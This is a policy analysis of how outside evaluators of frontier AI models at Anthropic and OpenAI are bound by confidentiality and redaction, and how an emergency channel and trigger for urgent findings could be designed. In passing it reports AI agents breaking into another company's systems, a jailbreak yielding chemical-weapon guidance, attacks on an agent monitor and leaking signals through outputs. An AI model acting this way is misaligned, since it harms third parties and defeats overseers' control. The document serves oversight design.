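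Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. An important difference in an emergency is that a bank examiner can report privately to the regulator, which can then act before the public hears anything. The public accounts of the METR agreement mention no authority that plays this role. Even other METR researchers who work with Anthropic are separate from the embedded team and can't see its work.

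METR already had its own confidentiality rules before this agreement. METR (2026) assigns information to six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed", partly to prevent leaks in conversation. These rules protect the company's secrets and probably make companies more willing to give METR access. They may also prevent an embedded evaluator who finds something frightening from asking the most knowledgeable colleague for a second opinion.

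### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their scope is much narrower than Anthropic's third tier.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has the most detailed public terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine their own controls or those of later models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, lists training code, datasets and intermediate versions of models among the material they can use. OpenAI limits their access to agreed questions, models and periods. It may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold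 it merely for being unfavourable.

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms for publication. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether anyone could detect the behaviour. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect those conclusions and readers' ability to check them.

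Conversations with OpenAI's staff fall under a stricter rule. Apollo can publish information from them only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides what Apollo calls a "formal attestation", which is a statement by the company, not the hardware attestation that enclaves use. If OpenAI refuses to provide one, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

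The rule is reasonable because an employee may be wrong or may be passing on a rumour. But suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that an internal model wrote a working attack on server software last month. Apollo would have to find the transcript itself, which it can't do if that model or month is outside the agreed scope, or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. That is better than Apollo withdrawing without explanation, but people running the vulnerable servers would learn nothing they could use.

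According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest people to authorise. It must send any follow-up on confidential information through OpenAI. METR's proposal for private staff interviews would have given evaluators considerably more freedom.

The other three agreements differ in purpose. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. It can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. METR and OpenAI had not settled the scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mowshowitz writes that Transluce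 will not be able to publish results about internal-only models, though he doesn't quote the relevant term. If he is right, Transluce could find a serious problem in a model that OpenAI uses every day for its own research and have no right to publish the finding.

Goodfire, which develops methods for looking inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Its role is closer to a contractor's, so limited publication rights are less surprising.

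Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues it falls short of the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. He points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the terms, saying they make it easy for the company to keep things hidden. Still, these are short first agreements, and Apollo's right to describe what it couldn't see or publish gives readers a way to notice the gaps.

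### What readers lose through redaction

A right to publish without veto is less useful if the company can redact the important parts. METR usually judges a redaction by whether the missing information matters to its conclusions. In the Frontier Risk Report, it let companies redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and it told readers only when it considered a redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it calls subjective. It also set "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions, and the report left out some interesting supporting details without any note.

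METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a chapter of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR had read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and it tried to mark where its conclusions depended on non-public evidence.

This test works well for readers who want to know whether to trust a conclusion, but less well for unexpected dangers. Suppose METR came across the server attack while assessing rogue deployments. If the attack made no difference to the conclusion about rogue deployments, the company could redact it without METR having to mention the redaction, even if the finding was very important to somebody else.

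A developer's feedback can also change a report in ways that redaction marks don't show. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published a report on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and stood by their findings.

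The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, but said their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This is a real case of the participation problem from the previous section, although it shows only that evaluators expect companies to react this way. A right to contest redactions doesn't help much here, since the evaluators changed the emphasis and tone themselves.

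Redaction went further in November 2026, when METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR stated that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, and Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates.

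ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He accepted that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said it redacted the details because they were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He also said this work was separate from the embedded evaluators, so it doesn't test the terms announced in October.

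McCandlish's second reason would apply even more strongly to an urgent danger. Nobody should publish a working attack on software that millions of people use, and an evaluator would probably agree to redact it. So a company can have a good reason to cut a report most heavily when the finding is most alarming. A redacted report can still state its main conclusion. After reading the November report, METR's Ajeya Cotra said publicly that Anthropic appeared to have crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. That general warning was useful to the public because it concerned the overall pace of AI development, but the operators of a particular server program would need to know which program and which flaw.

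### Publishing later and warning now

The table compares the agreements on the questions that matter most in an emergency.

| Agreement | Clause for urgent danger | Who may learn of a finding before publication | Limit on review time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Not found in the public terms | The company concerned, then all participants through a draft | One week's notice of the draft; no limit found for approving non-public information |
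| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Not found in the public terms | Anthropic, which must approve the report | Not found in the public terms |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Not found in the public terms | Anthropic's staff and METR's separate team | Not found in the public terms |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Not found in the public terms | OpenAI, with follow-up on confidential matters through the company | Not found in the public terms |
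| OpenAI and METR, Transluce or Goodfire | Not found in the public terms | OpenAI; no outside recipient found | Not found in the public terms |

Past reports give some idea of how long publication takes. METR reviewed a version of Anthropic's sabotage report dated 11 February 2026 and published its review on 12 March, 29 days later. The Frontier Risk Report came out in May, at least six weeks after its assessment period ended on 16 March. For the November report, METR was still receiving data in late October and published on 5 November. These speeds are sensible for careful research, but a working attack on common server software could do a lot of damage in a week.

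An evaluator with METR's rights at Anthropic might be able to write a one-page warning on the day it found the attack, without waiting for a full report. Anthropic would have no veto, but the warning's timing would depend on how long Anthropic could spend on redactions. If the contract allows one day, the evaluator could warn people almost as quickly as it could with an explicit right to issue warnings. Without a limit, Anthropic could delay the warning just by continuing its review.

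Even a fast public warning may be the wrong kind of disclosure. Naming the flaw could start attackers looking for it at the same time as the people trying to repair it, but if Anthropic redacted the name, the warning would be safe to publish and nearly useless. The evaluator would do more good by privately giving the full details only to the software's maintainers. A right to publish reports doesn't obviously include a right to do this. An evaluator might breach its confidentiality agreement by privately telling one outsider, even if it could lawfully publish a redacted account a month later.

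In most cases the evaluator can tell the company, and the company can call the maintainers the same day. Evaluators already tell companies about flaws in the companies' own systems. In October 2026 METR announced that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI was the right organisation to tell because it could fix them.

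The missing clause matters when the company disagrees that the finding is serious, wants more time, or has a reason to withhold it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and any company in that position might prefer to delay news of a dangerous model by a few weeks. Under the published terms, an embedded evaluator could argue its case inside the company and publish what it was allowed to, but it would have no stated right to alert the people at risk in the meantime.

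## When a finding counts as an emergency

A release policy that gave evaluators an emergency channel for alerting people at risk would need a trigger, the condition for using that channel. No AI developer seems to have published such a trigger. The nearest equivalents are the capability thresholds developers use to decide how to protect and release a model, and these fit the purpose badly. The rest of this section is ordinary reasoning about probability and cost, with invented rates and dollar amounts.

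### What the trigger has to test

Suppose A and B add a program to the enclave that flags suspicious transcripts, and it flags the server attack. Whether this is an emergency depends on how severe and urgent the danger is, how confident the evaluator can be, whether A already knows and is acting, and whether disclosure would reduce the harm.

Severity means how much harm could come to people outside the agreement. Developers set very high thresholds in their own policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and its threshold for novel biological weapons concerns events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. An attack on common server software could cost billions of dollars and still fall far below that level. If A and B copied this standard, the evaluator would have to stay silent about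 such an attack.

A danger is urgent if the harm would probably arrive before the ordinary process could deal with it. Whether the server attack is urgent depends on when customers can use the model. The enclave erases the attack code when it shuts down, so no criminal has it. But the flaw is still in the software, and if A already sells access, any customer might get the model to find the flaw again. If A plans to release the model in six months, there is time for a slower route.

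Confidence in a finding depends partly on the test conditions. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that more access, information and time would make evaluators less likely to miss real dangers or overstate risks. They note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers would state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. A and B could write such a statement into their policy before the test, when neither knows which of them it will favour.

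The trigger has to cover both whether the owner knows about a danger and whether it is acting on it, because an owner can know without acting. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached OpenAI's most serious level of cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. An evaluator who discovered the same capability that week would have had little to add.

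An enclave makes this harder to judge. A receives only the three fields, so it can't know about the attack unless its own tests have turned up something similar. That is possible, since some developers watch their models closely. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But no program in the enclave can look up what A knows. Somebody has to ask A, which reveals part of the finding.

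Finally, disclosure can make a real, severe and urgent danger worse, depending on who receives the warning and how much it contains. This risk was part of Anthropic's case for redacting METR's November report. For dangerous details in general, McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving them out of the public report, giving them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publishing that party's statement.

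### How much an alarm proves

Suppose 2% of runs contain a real emergency. The program flags 90% of these, but it also wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs. That sounds like a good program, yet most of its alarms are false, because harmless runs are 49 times as common as emergencies. The chance that a flagged run is a real emergency is

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%.

A second test with the same error rates helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the program's. The table covers 20,000 runs.

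| | Real emergencies | Harmless runs | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All runs | 400 | 19,600 | 2% |
| Flagged by the program | 360 | 980 | 27% |
| Flagged by both tests | 324 | 49 | 87% |

The second test has a price. Requiring both alarms raises the number of missed emergencies from 40 to 76.

The result is also sensitive to the assumption that 2% of runs are emergencies, and nobody knows the true rate. If it were only 0.2%, one alarm would mean about a 3% chance that the danger was real, and two alarms about 39%.

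Running the same program twice doesn't have this effect. If it mistakes harmless textbook exercises for working attacks, it will probably do so each time it reads the same transcript, so it will flag the same 980 harmless runs and the chance will stay at 27%. A different program with most of the same flaws is only slightly better. If it also flagged 80% of the first program's false alarms, two alarms would mean a 29% chance. Repetition does help with random errors, such as those of a language model that gives different answers on different readings.

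For the server attack, a much better second test is to run the code against a clean copy of the software and see whether it gains control. This test can still go wrong if the copy is badly configured, but that error has little to do with misreading a textbook exercise. Where no such check exists, the parties could use five language models from different organisations and require three to agree. This would also stop any one model from raising a false alarm as a hidden signal. Models trained on much the same text will still share some mistakes.

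### When a warning is worth its cost

A 27% chance may be enough for a quiet phone call and far too little for publishing a transcript. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, B the harm that disclosure would avert if it is real, and K the cost of disclosing, which is the same whether the danger is real or not. On average, disclosure does more good than harm if

pB > K,

or equivalently if p is greater than K/B.

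B is the harm that the warning averts, which can be much smaller than the total harm. Suppose the server attack would cause $100 million of damage, a private warning to the software's maintainers would prevent 60% of it, and A had a 50% chance of warning them in time anyway. Then B is 100 × 0.6 × 0.5 = $30 million. If the warning costs $5 million in exposed secrets and lost trust, the evaluator should give it whenever p is above 5/30, or about 17%, so one alarm is enough. Sending the whole transcript to several organisations might cost $20 million. If that averted no more harm, p would have to be above about 67%, and the evaluator would need the second alarm.

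The evaluator can also use the formula to decide whether to wait for that second alarm. Acting on the first alarm has an expected benefit of 0.27 × 30 − 5, or about $3 million. If the second test takes two days, waiting avoids most false alarms, but some of the damage may happen in the meantime. With these numbers, waiting is better only if B is still at least about $18 million when the result arrives, so the evaluator should warn at once if the delay would reduce B by more than about 40%.

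B can even be negative. If A's model found a flaw that attackers could exploit faster than anyone could repair it, publishing the flaw would do harm. More confidence that the danger was real would then strengthen the case for staying silent or telling only the maintainers.

The rule leads to too many disclosures when B is very large. Suppose an evaluator believes a warning would avert $100 billion of harm at a cost of $10 million. The rule then favours disclosure whenever p is above 0.01%. With the program described above, even a run that isn't flagged has about a 0.2% chance of being an emergency. An evaluator who applied the rule literally would therefore disclose after every run, including those with no evidence of danger, and soon nobody would submit a model. Requiring a minimum value of p, whatever the stakes, would prevent this.

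The people making the estimates also have a stake in the outcome. An alarmed evaluator will probably overestimate B, while an owner will overestimate K. It would be sensible for the parties to agree on K/B before the test for each type of danger they can foresee, so that afterwards they need to argue only about p.

### Numbers, lists and judgement

The parties could base the emergency trigger on a fixed number, a list of dangers, or the judgement of named people. These options differ mainly in whether code in the enclave can apply the trigger and in what happens when a danger arises that nobody expected.

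| Trigger | Can code in the enclave apply it? | What happens with an unforeseen danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A number, such as score band 4 | Yes | No alarm, unless it happens to affect the score |
| A list, such as "working attack on widely used software" | Yes, if a program can recognise each item | No alarm |
| Judgement by named people | No, but code can choose what they read | They can act on it, if they see it |

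A numerical threshold is the easiest kind to check and the hardest to dispute afterwards. The server attack would still not have met one, because A's model was in band 1. Most developers avoid relying on numbers in their policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) names xAI and Magic as exceptions that emphasise quantitative benchmarks, and quotes Microsoft's view that qualitative thresholds "offer important flexibility".

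OpenAI has since moved somewhat towards numerical measures. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, it proposed shared safety standards for the industry. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), one candidate measure is perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts text. An enclave could easily calculate it. But OpenAI cautions that intelligence scores alone don't guarantee that people can control a model. Such scores also wouldn't reveal a particular attack.

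Even a precise numerical threshold needs a rule for handling uncertainty. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns a doubling of the rate of AI progress. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This result would meet a trigger of "at least 2" if the policy used the top of the interval, but not if it used the best estimate. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that including recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9, and an outsider can include those only if the owner provides the data.

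A list lets the trigger cover different kinds of danger, each with its own check. It suits anything a program can test directly, such as whether an attack works. It suits biology less well, because software can't establish that a recipe for a pathogen would work in a laboratory. Someone also has to think of each item beforehand, as with the fourth field that A and B could have added to their schema.

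Only people can recognise a danger that nobody described in advance, and they have to see it to do so. The enclave could show them every transcript that the program flags as odd, plus a random 1% of the rest. The random sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one example of the alarming behaviour if it appeared in 50 transcripts, but only a 1% chance if it appeared in one. A would expose some harmless transcripts in return for this modest protection.

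Informed people also disagree. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed its acceleration threshold by 15 July. METR calculated from the figures in Anthropic's private report that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. It thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it hadn't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The people involved had the relevant expertise, so choosing qualified people to decide won't prevent disagreement. The policy should specify how many of them must agree and what happens if they can't.

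The best arrangement is probably a mixture in which code handles the listed dangers and two of three named people, none employed by A or B, can act on anything else.

### Thresholds written for deployment decisions

Adopting an existing threshold would save A and B a lot of negotiation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels, "High" and "Critical". According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capabilities could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical ones could create unprecedented routes. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

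Neither level works well for the server attack. One attack on one program doesn't show that a model can break into many well-protected systems, so the evaluator couldn't call it Critical. A trigger set at High would be too low, because OpenAI had already assessed earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol at that level. It would have gone off for a model already in use, whether or not the test found anything new.

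Two of Anthropic's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one concerns automated research. None concerns cyberattacks, though METR listed cyber operations among the threats an earlier version of the policy covered. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the omission odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice. If A and B used Anthropic's thresholds as their list of dangers, the list wouldn't include the server attack.

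These gaps are understandable given what the thresholds are for. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original version of Anthropic's policy matched each capability level with protections, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place. Crossing a threshold means that a developer should protect a model better, but it doesn't necessarily mean that somebody outside the company needs to know immediately.

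Some thresholds are deliberately set early, so a model can cross one while the present danger is small. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed its early-warning threshold. Under this threshold, Anthropic also counts a doubling of progress that it expects but hasn't yet observed. On 10 November it declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models, as Zinner reports. The day before, it had said that its newest released model didn't appear to meet the threshold, so an evaluator testing that model might have found nothing to disclose.

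Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold also takes time. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra on 7 August and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, after gathering more evidence. Those 25 days were reasonable for choosing safeguards, and OpenAI had warned the public at the start. But an evaluator whose trigger for disclosure was "the model is Critical" would have had to wait until 1 September. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly. Thirty days is slow for an emergency, though quick for an analysis, and the period starts only when Anthropic makes the determination.

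The owner usually decides whether its model has crossed a threshold, and can rewrite the threshold. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that ruling out one of its research thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and the changes included a clearer definition of the doubling and a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI also began rewriting its framework after the Hugging Face attack. These changes may well be improvements, but A and B should copy the exact wording they want into their own policy, since a reference to "A's current threshold" would let A change the trigger without B's agreement.

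A crossed threshold is still a reason to investigate further. The evaluator could ask the owner a confidential question or run the second test, and use the emergency channel only if the finding passed the other tests.

### Appeals inside the enclave

In the auditor-in-a-box prototype, a party that appeals a flag has a limited time to supply exonerating evidence. It can provide missing context or propose a further question whose answer should clear it. The enclave evaluates this evidence under prompts that both sides have already signed, so the flagged party can't use the appeal to smuggle data out, and the other side can't use it to widen the investigation.

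For the server attack, A might submit proof that the maintainers fixed the flaw last year. The enclave could check the proof without showing A the transcript, which contains the evaluator's secret questions.

Appeals allow a more sensitive detector, since owners can correct some of its false alarms. Suppose owners successfully appeal 90% of the false alarms in the table above, but also 10% of the real emergencies. After one alarm and a failed appeal, 324 real emergencies and 98 false alarms remain, so the chance that the danger is real rises from 27% to 77%.

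The prototype's designers assume that evidence exists to refute every false alarm, which seems too optimistic. A can show that a flaw is old or that an attack fails, but it may have no way to show that a plausible biological recipe wouldn't work. A failed appeal is therefore weaker evidence of a real emergency for some dangers than for others.

A dishonest owner could also submit slightly different appeals until one fooled the language model. To discourage this, the designers propose a public ledger whose entries nobody can edit. It records each flag, each appeal and its outcome, and the language model adds a few words describing each successful appeal, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." The ledger would show a long series of rejections for an owner that kept probing, rather than the occasional successful appeal expected of an honest one.

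The ledger has two weaknesses. First, the language model is open, so A can rehearse its appeal thousands of times on a private copy and file only the version that works. The public record would show only that one success. Rehearsal is harder because A doesn't know the exact transcript, but it is still possible. Second, the ledger reveals information that the output schema was meant to withhold. A five-word summary drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words can carry about 50 bits, compared with 3 bits for A's biology result and score band. A and B could replace the summary with one of eight fixed reasons, which would carry 3 bits, but B would still learn that an alarm had occurred, even if it was false.

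### Delay and deadlines

Even an honest appeal takes time, and an owner may file one only to cause delay. If A's new model is due for release on Friday, A has a reason to spend the week filing weak evidence. Each day of delay lowers B in the decision rule, so an owner that can't disprove a danger may still be able to make the warning useless by delaying it.

The obvious solution is to set a deadline before the test. A might have 24 hours and one appeal per alarm, with disclosure going ahead if the time runs out. But an honest owner whose only expert is unavailable may not be able to contest a false alarm in time, and it would then be disclosed. A longer deadline would give A more time to respond but increase the risk to everyone who uses the software.

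The parties can soften this choice by delaying only the expensive part of the disclosure. In the example above, one alarm already justified the $5 million private warning, so it needn't wait for an appeal. One alarm was not enough to justify the $20 million release of the transcript, so that can wait 24 hours. An evaluator could abuse the quick warning too, so the parties would need a penalty for alarms raised in bad faith.

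A deadline is also useless if A hosts the enclave and switches it off, destroying both the appeal and the evidence. If A is the host, the alarm should reach someone outside before the appeal starts, and the policy should treat a shutdown during the appeal as a loss for A. An ordinary power cut could then count against A, so A has good reason to let someone else host the machine.

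## The emergency channel

An alarm that meets the trigger is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it, so the release policy has to specify whom to tell, how much to tell them and how soon. No AI developer or evaluator seems to have published a design for such an emergency channel, so A and B would have to design their own. They could borrow from computer security, where people have debated the same questions for decades, and from systems that cryptographers built for other purposes.

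### Who hears, and how much

People who can act on a danger need very different amounts of detail. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), distinguishes three audiences for evaluation results. Developers may need detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, to fix their models. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive sensitive material under suitable controls. The public should get enough to understand a result but nothing that would help an attacker. The post is about ordinary reporting and does not cover a rival like B, which badly wants to know the result but has no legitimate use for the details.

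For the server attack, A and B might agree on the following ladder.

| Recipient | Content | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's safety staff | Category, severity and the attack code, without the evaluator's questions | At the first alarm |
| The software's maintainers | The flaw and the attack code, without A's name | At the first alarm |
| One named executive each at A and B | Category and severity | Once a second test confirms the alarm |
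| A government AI institute | The full transcript, in confidence | Once A's 24-hour appeal has also failed or expired |
| The public | A short notice that a danger exists, with details only after a repair | A week later |

The first message goes to A's safety staff because they can filter the model's answers or hold back its release, and telling them exposes none of A's secrets. They may lack the authority to delay a launch, so the next message goes to executives who have it. The institute can read the whole transcript, check whether A's fix works, and ask other developers whether their models can do the same.

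The maintainers need to know about the flaw but not about A's model. The flaw existed before the model found it, so A gives up fairly little by letting the enclave warn them. A biological finding is harder to disclose this way, because it is mostly about what the model can do and there is no maintainer to warn.

Each step of the ladder should happen on schedule whether or not the previous recipient replies. If the ladder required A to acknowledge each alarm, A could stop it by not answering. In October 2025 the researcher Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and attached redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that he received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that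 fear of liability partly explains such silence, since a company that documents a risk may be helping future plaintiffs prove negligence.

### Deadlines in computer security

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, solves this problem with fixed deadlines. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days from the team's report to repair the flaw. If the vendor repairs it in time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the repair, which gives users time to install it. For example, a repair on day 83 leads to publication on day 113. If there is no repair by day 90, the team publishes the details that day.

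A vendor that expects to repair the flaw within 14 days after the 90-day deadline can ask for a grace period, which moves publication to day 120. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the deadline shrinks to 7 days and the grace period to 3, though users still get 30 days to install the fix if the vendor repairs the flaw in time. The vendor and Project Zero can agree to publish earlier than the policy indicates, but the vendor can't veto publication.

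The vendor also knows all this from the start, because the first report includes a standard statement of the deadline (Google Project Zero, 2019). The public terms of the AI evaluation agreements of autumn 2026 contain no comparable limit. A and B could adopt one quite easily, with a shorter deadline if A's usage records show that customers have already got the model to write the attack.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of an additional early step. About a week after reporting a flaw, it announces that the flaw exists and names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline (Willis, 2025). Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind, joined the trial. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier says he has mixed feelings about the change.

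The week-old notice resembles the public step of A and B's ladder. Like any public warning that names the product, it can draw attackers' attention to that product. This may matter less for popular server software, which attackers presumably study anyway.

### Reporting flaws and capabilities in AI

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposes that the AI community adopt three practices from software security. Evaluators would submit standard flaw reports. Developers would run disclosure programmes and coordinate on flaws that affect several companies' models. They would also offer safe harbours, which are promises not to punish researchers who test their models in good faith.

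Practice fell short of this in August 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies required a nondisclosure agreement with no end date for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, which kept researchers from telling governments or other developers. Developers also graded the severity of reports themselves, often by rubrics that researchers couldn't see. Anthropic had recently opened a less restrictive programme for cyber jailbreaks of one model, Fable 5. Anyone could report without a nondisclosure agreement and tell other affected developers.

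Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once. All of them would then keep quiet for a limited period while developers worked on a fix. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work in computer security since 1988, and FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already passes AI reports to CERT. Notifying everyone at once removes A's head start, which helps if A is likely to stall but does harm if the alarm is false. Because 73% of first alarms are false, A and B have a good reason to notify A first.

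These proposals mainly concern outsiders who test models already on sale. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) is closer to A and B's case because it covers dangerous abilities that contracted evaluators find before release. Whoever finds the ability reports it to the developer and to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator sorts the reports and sends the serious ones to "defenders", such as the agency responsible for cybersecurity, other AI companies or firms that synthesise DNA. Defenders hear before the public so they have as much time as possible to prepare.

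In the proposal's hypothetical cyber example, a developer finds partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The developer reports this to the coordinator, who passes the report to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA repeats the test, is alarmed, and informs the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model.

The example goes smoothly partly because the developer reports on itself. The proposal's researchers found no clear way to settle disputes between an evaluator and a developer over how serious a finding was, and no deadlines for reporting. They also noted that evaluators without a trusted way to report may go public too early and accidentally alert criminals. Even a secretive owner therefore has a reason to want an emergency channel.

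### Where the comparison fails

Software vendors can usually fix a flaw and send the fix to everybody, but A can't fix a capability that way. It can block certain prompts or withdraw the model, but the capability stays in the weights, and if A has published the weights, nobody can recall them. Google has declined to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because it says fixing them takes long-term effort across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. They may well be right about jailbreaks, but blocking a jailbreak closes only one route to the capability.

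Sometimes people can fix the weaknesses a dangerous model would exploit instead of changing the model. In the hypothetical cyber example, government agencies use the model to find and patch flaws across the country's infrastructure. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and achieves very little with it. This approach would probably work for the server attack. It would not work for a model that could design a new pathogen, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than 90 days.

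This also changes what should happen at the deadline. Project Zero can threaten to publish because users can then protect themselves or switch to another product, which hurts the vendor. Publishing a recipe for a pathogen would hurt everyone else much more than it would hurt A, so A wouldn't believe the threat. For capabilities, the deadline should trigger a message to the next recipient on the ladder and never trigger the release of dangerous details to the public.

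Security researchers also differ from A and B's evaluator in that they hold the details of the flaw themselves and could publish against the vendor's wishes. Under A and B's policy, only the enclave holds the transcript, and it is about to wipe itself, so the channel has to be part of the program the enclave runs.

### A second output schema

In the simplest version, both sides agree beforehand on a second output schema, which the enclave uses only when the trigger fires. The schema might contain a category (cyber, biological or chemical, loss of control, or other) and a severity from 1 to 4, giving 16 possible messages.

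OpenAI has been testing something similar for business customers whose prompts it promises not to keep. An automated system looks for misuse across a customer's related conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company sees only an alert's category and severity, while the customer receives the full alert and may choose to share more. The content stays on the customer's machines or, in a version under development, on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys the customer controls. A corresponds to the customer, since A would get the details and B would get the code.

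The category "other" exists because nobody can foresee everything. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose chips that would let rival states verify claims about each other's AI, including test results. They expect that listing every worrying capability in advance will be difficult.

Once the run has begun, neither developer can enlarge such a message, and a developer can stop one only if it hosts the enclave and can switch it off. Either developer can refuse the second schema during negotiations.

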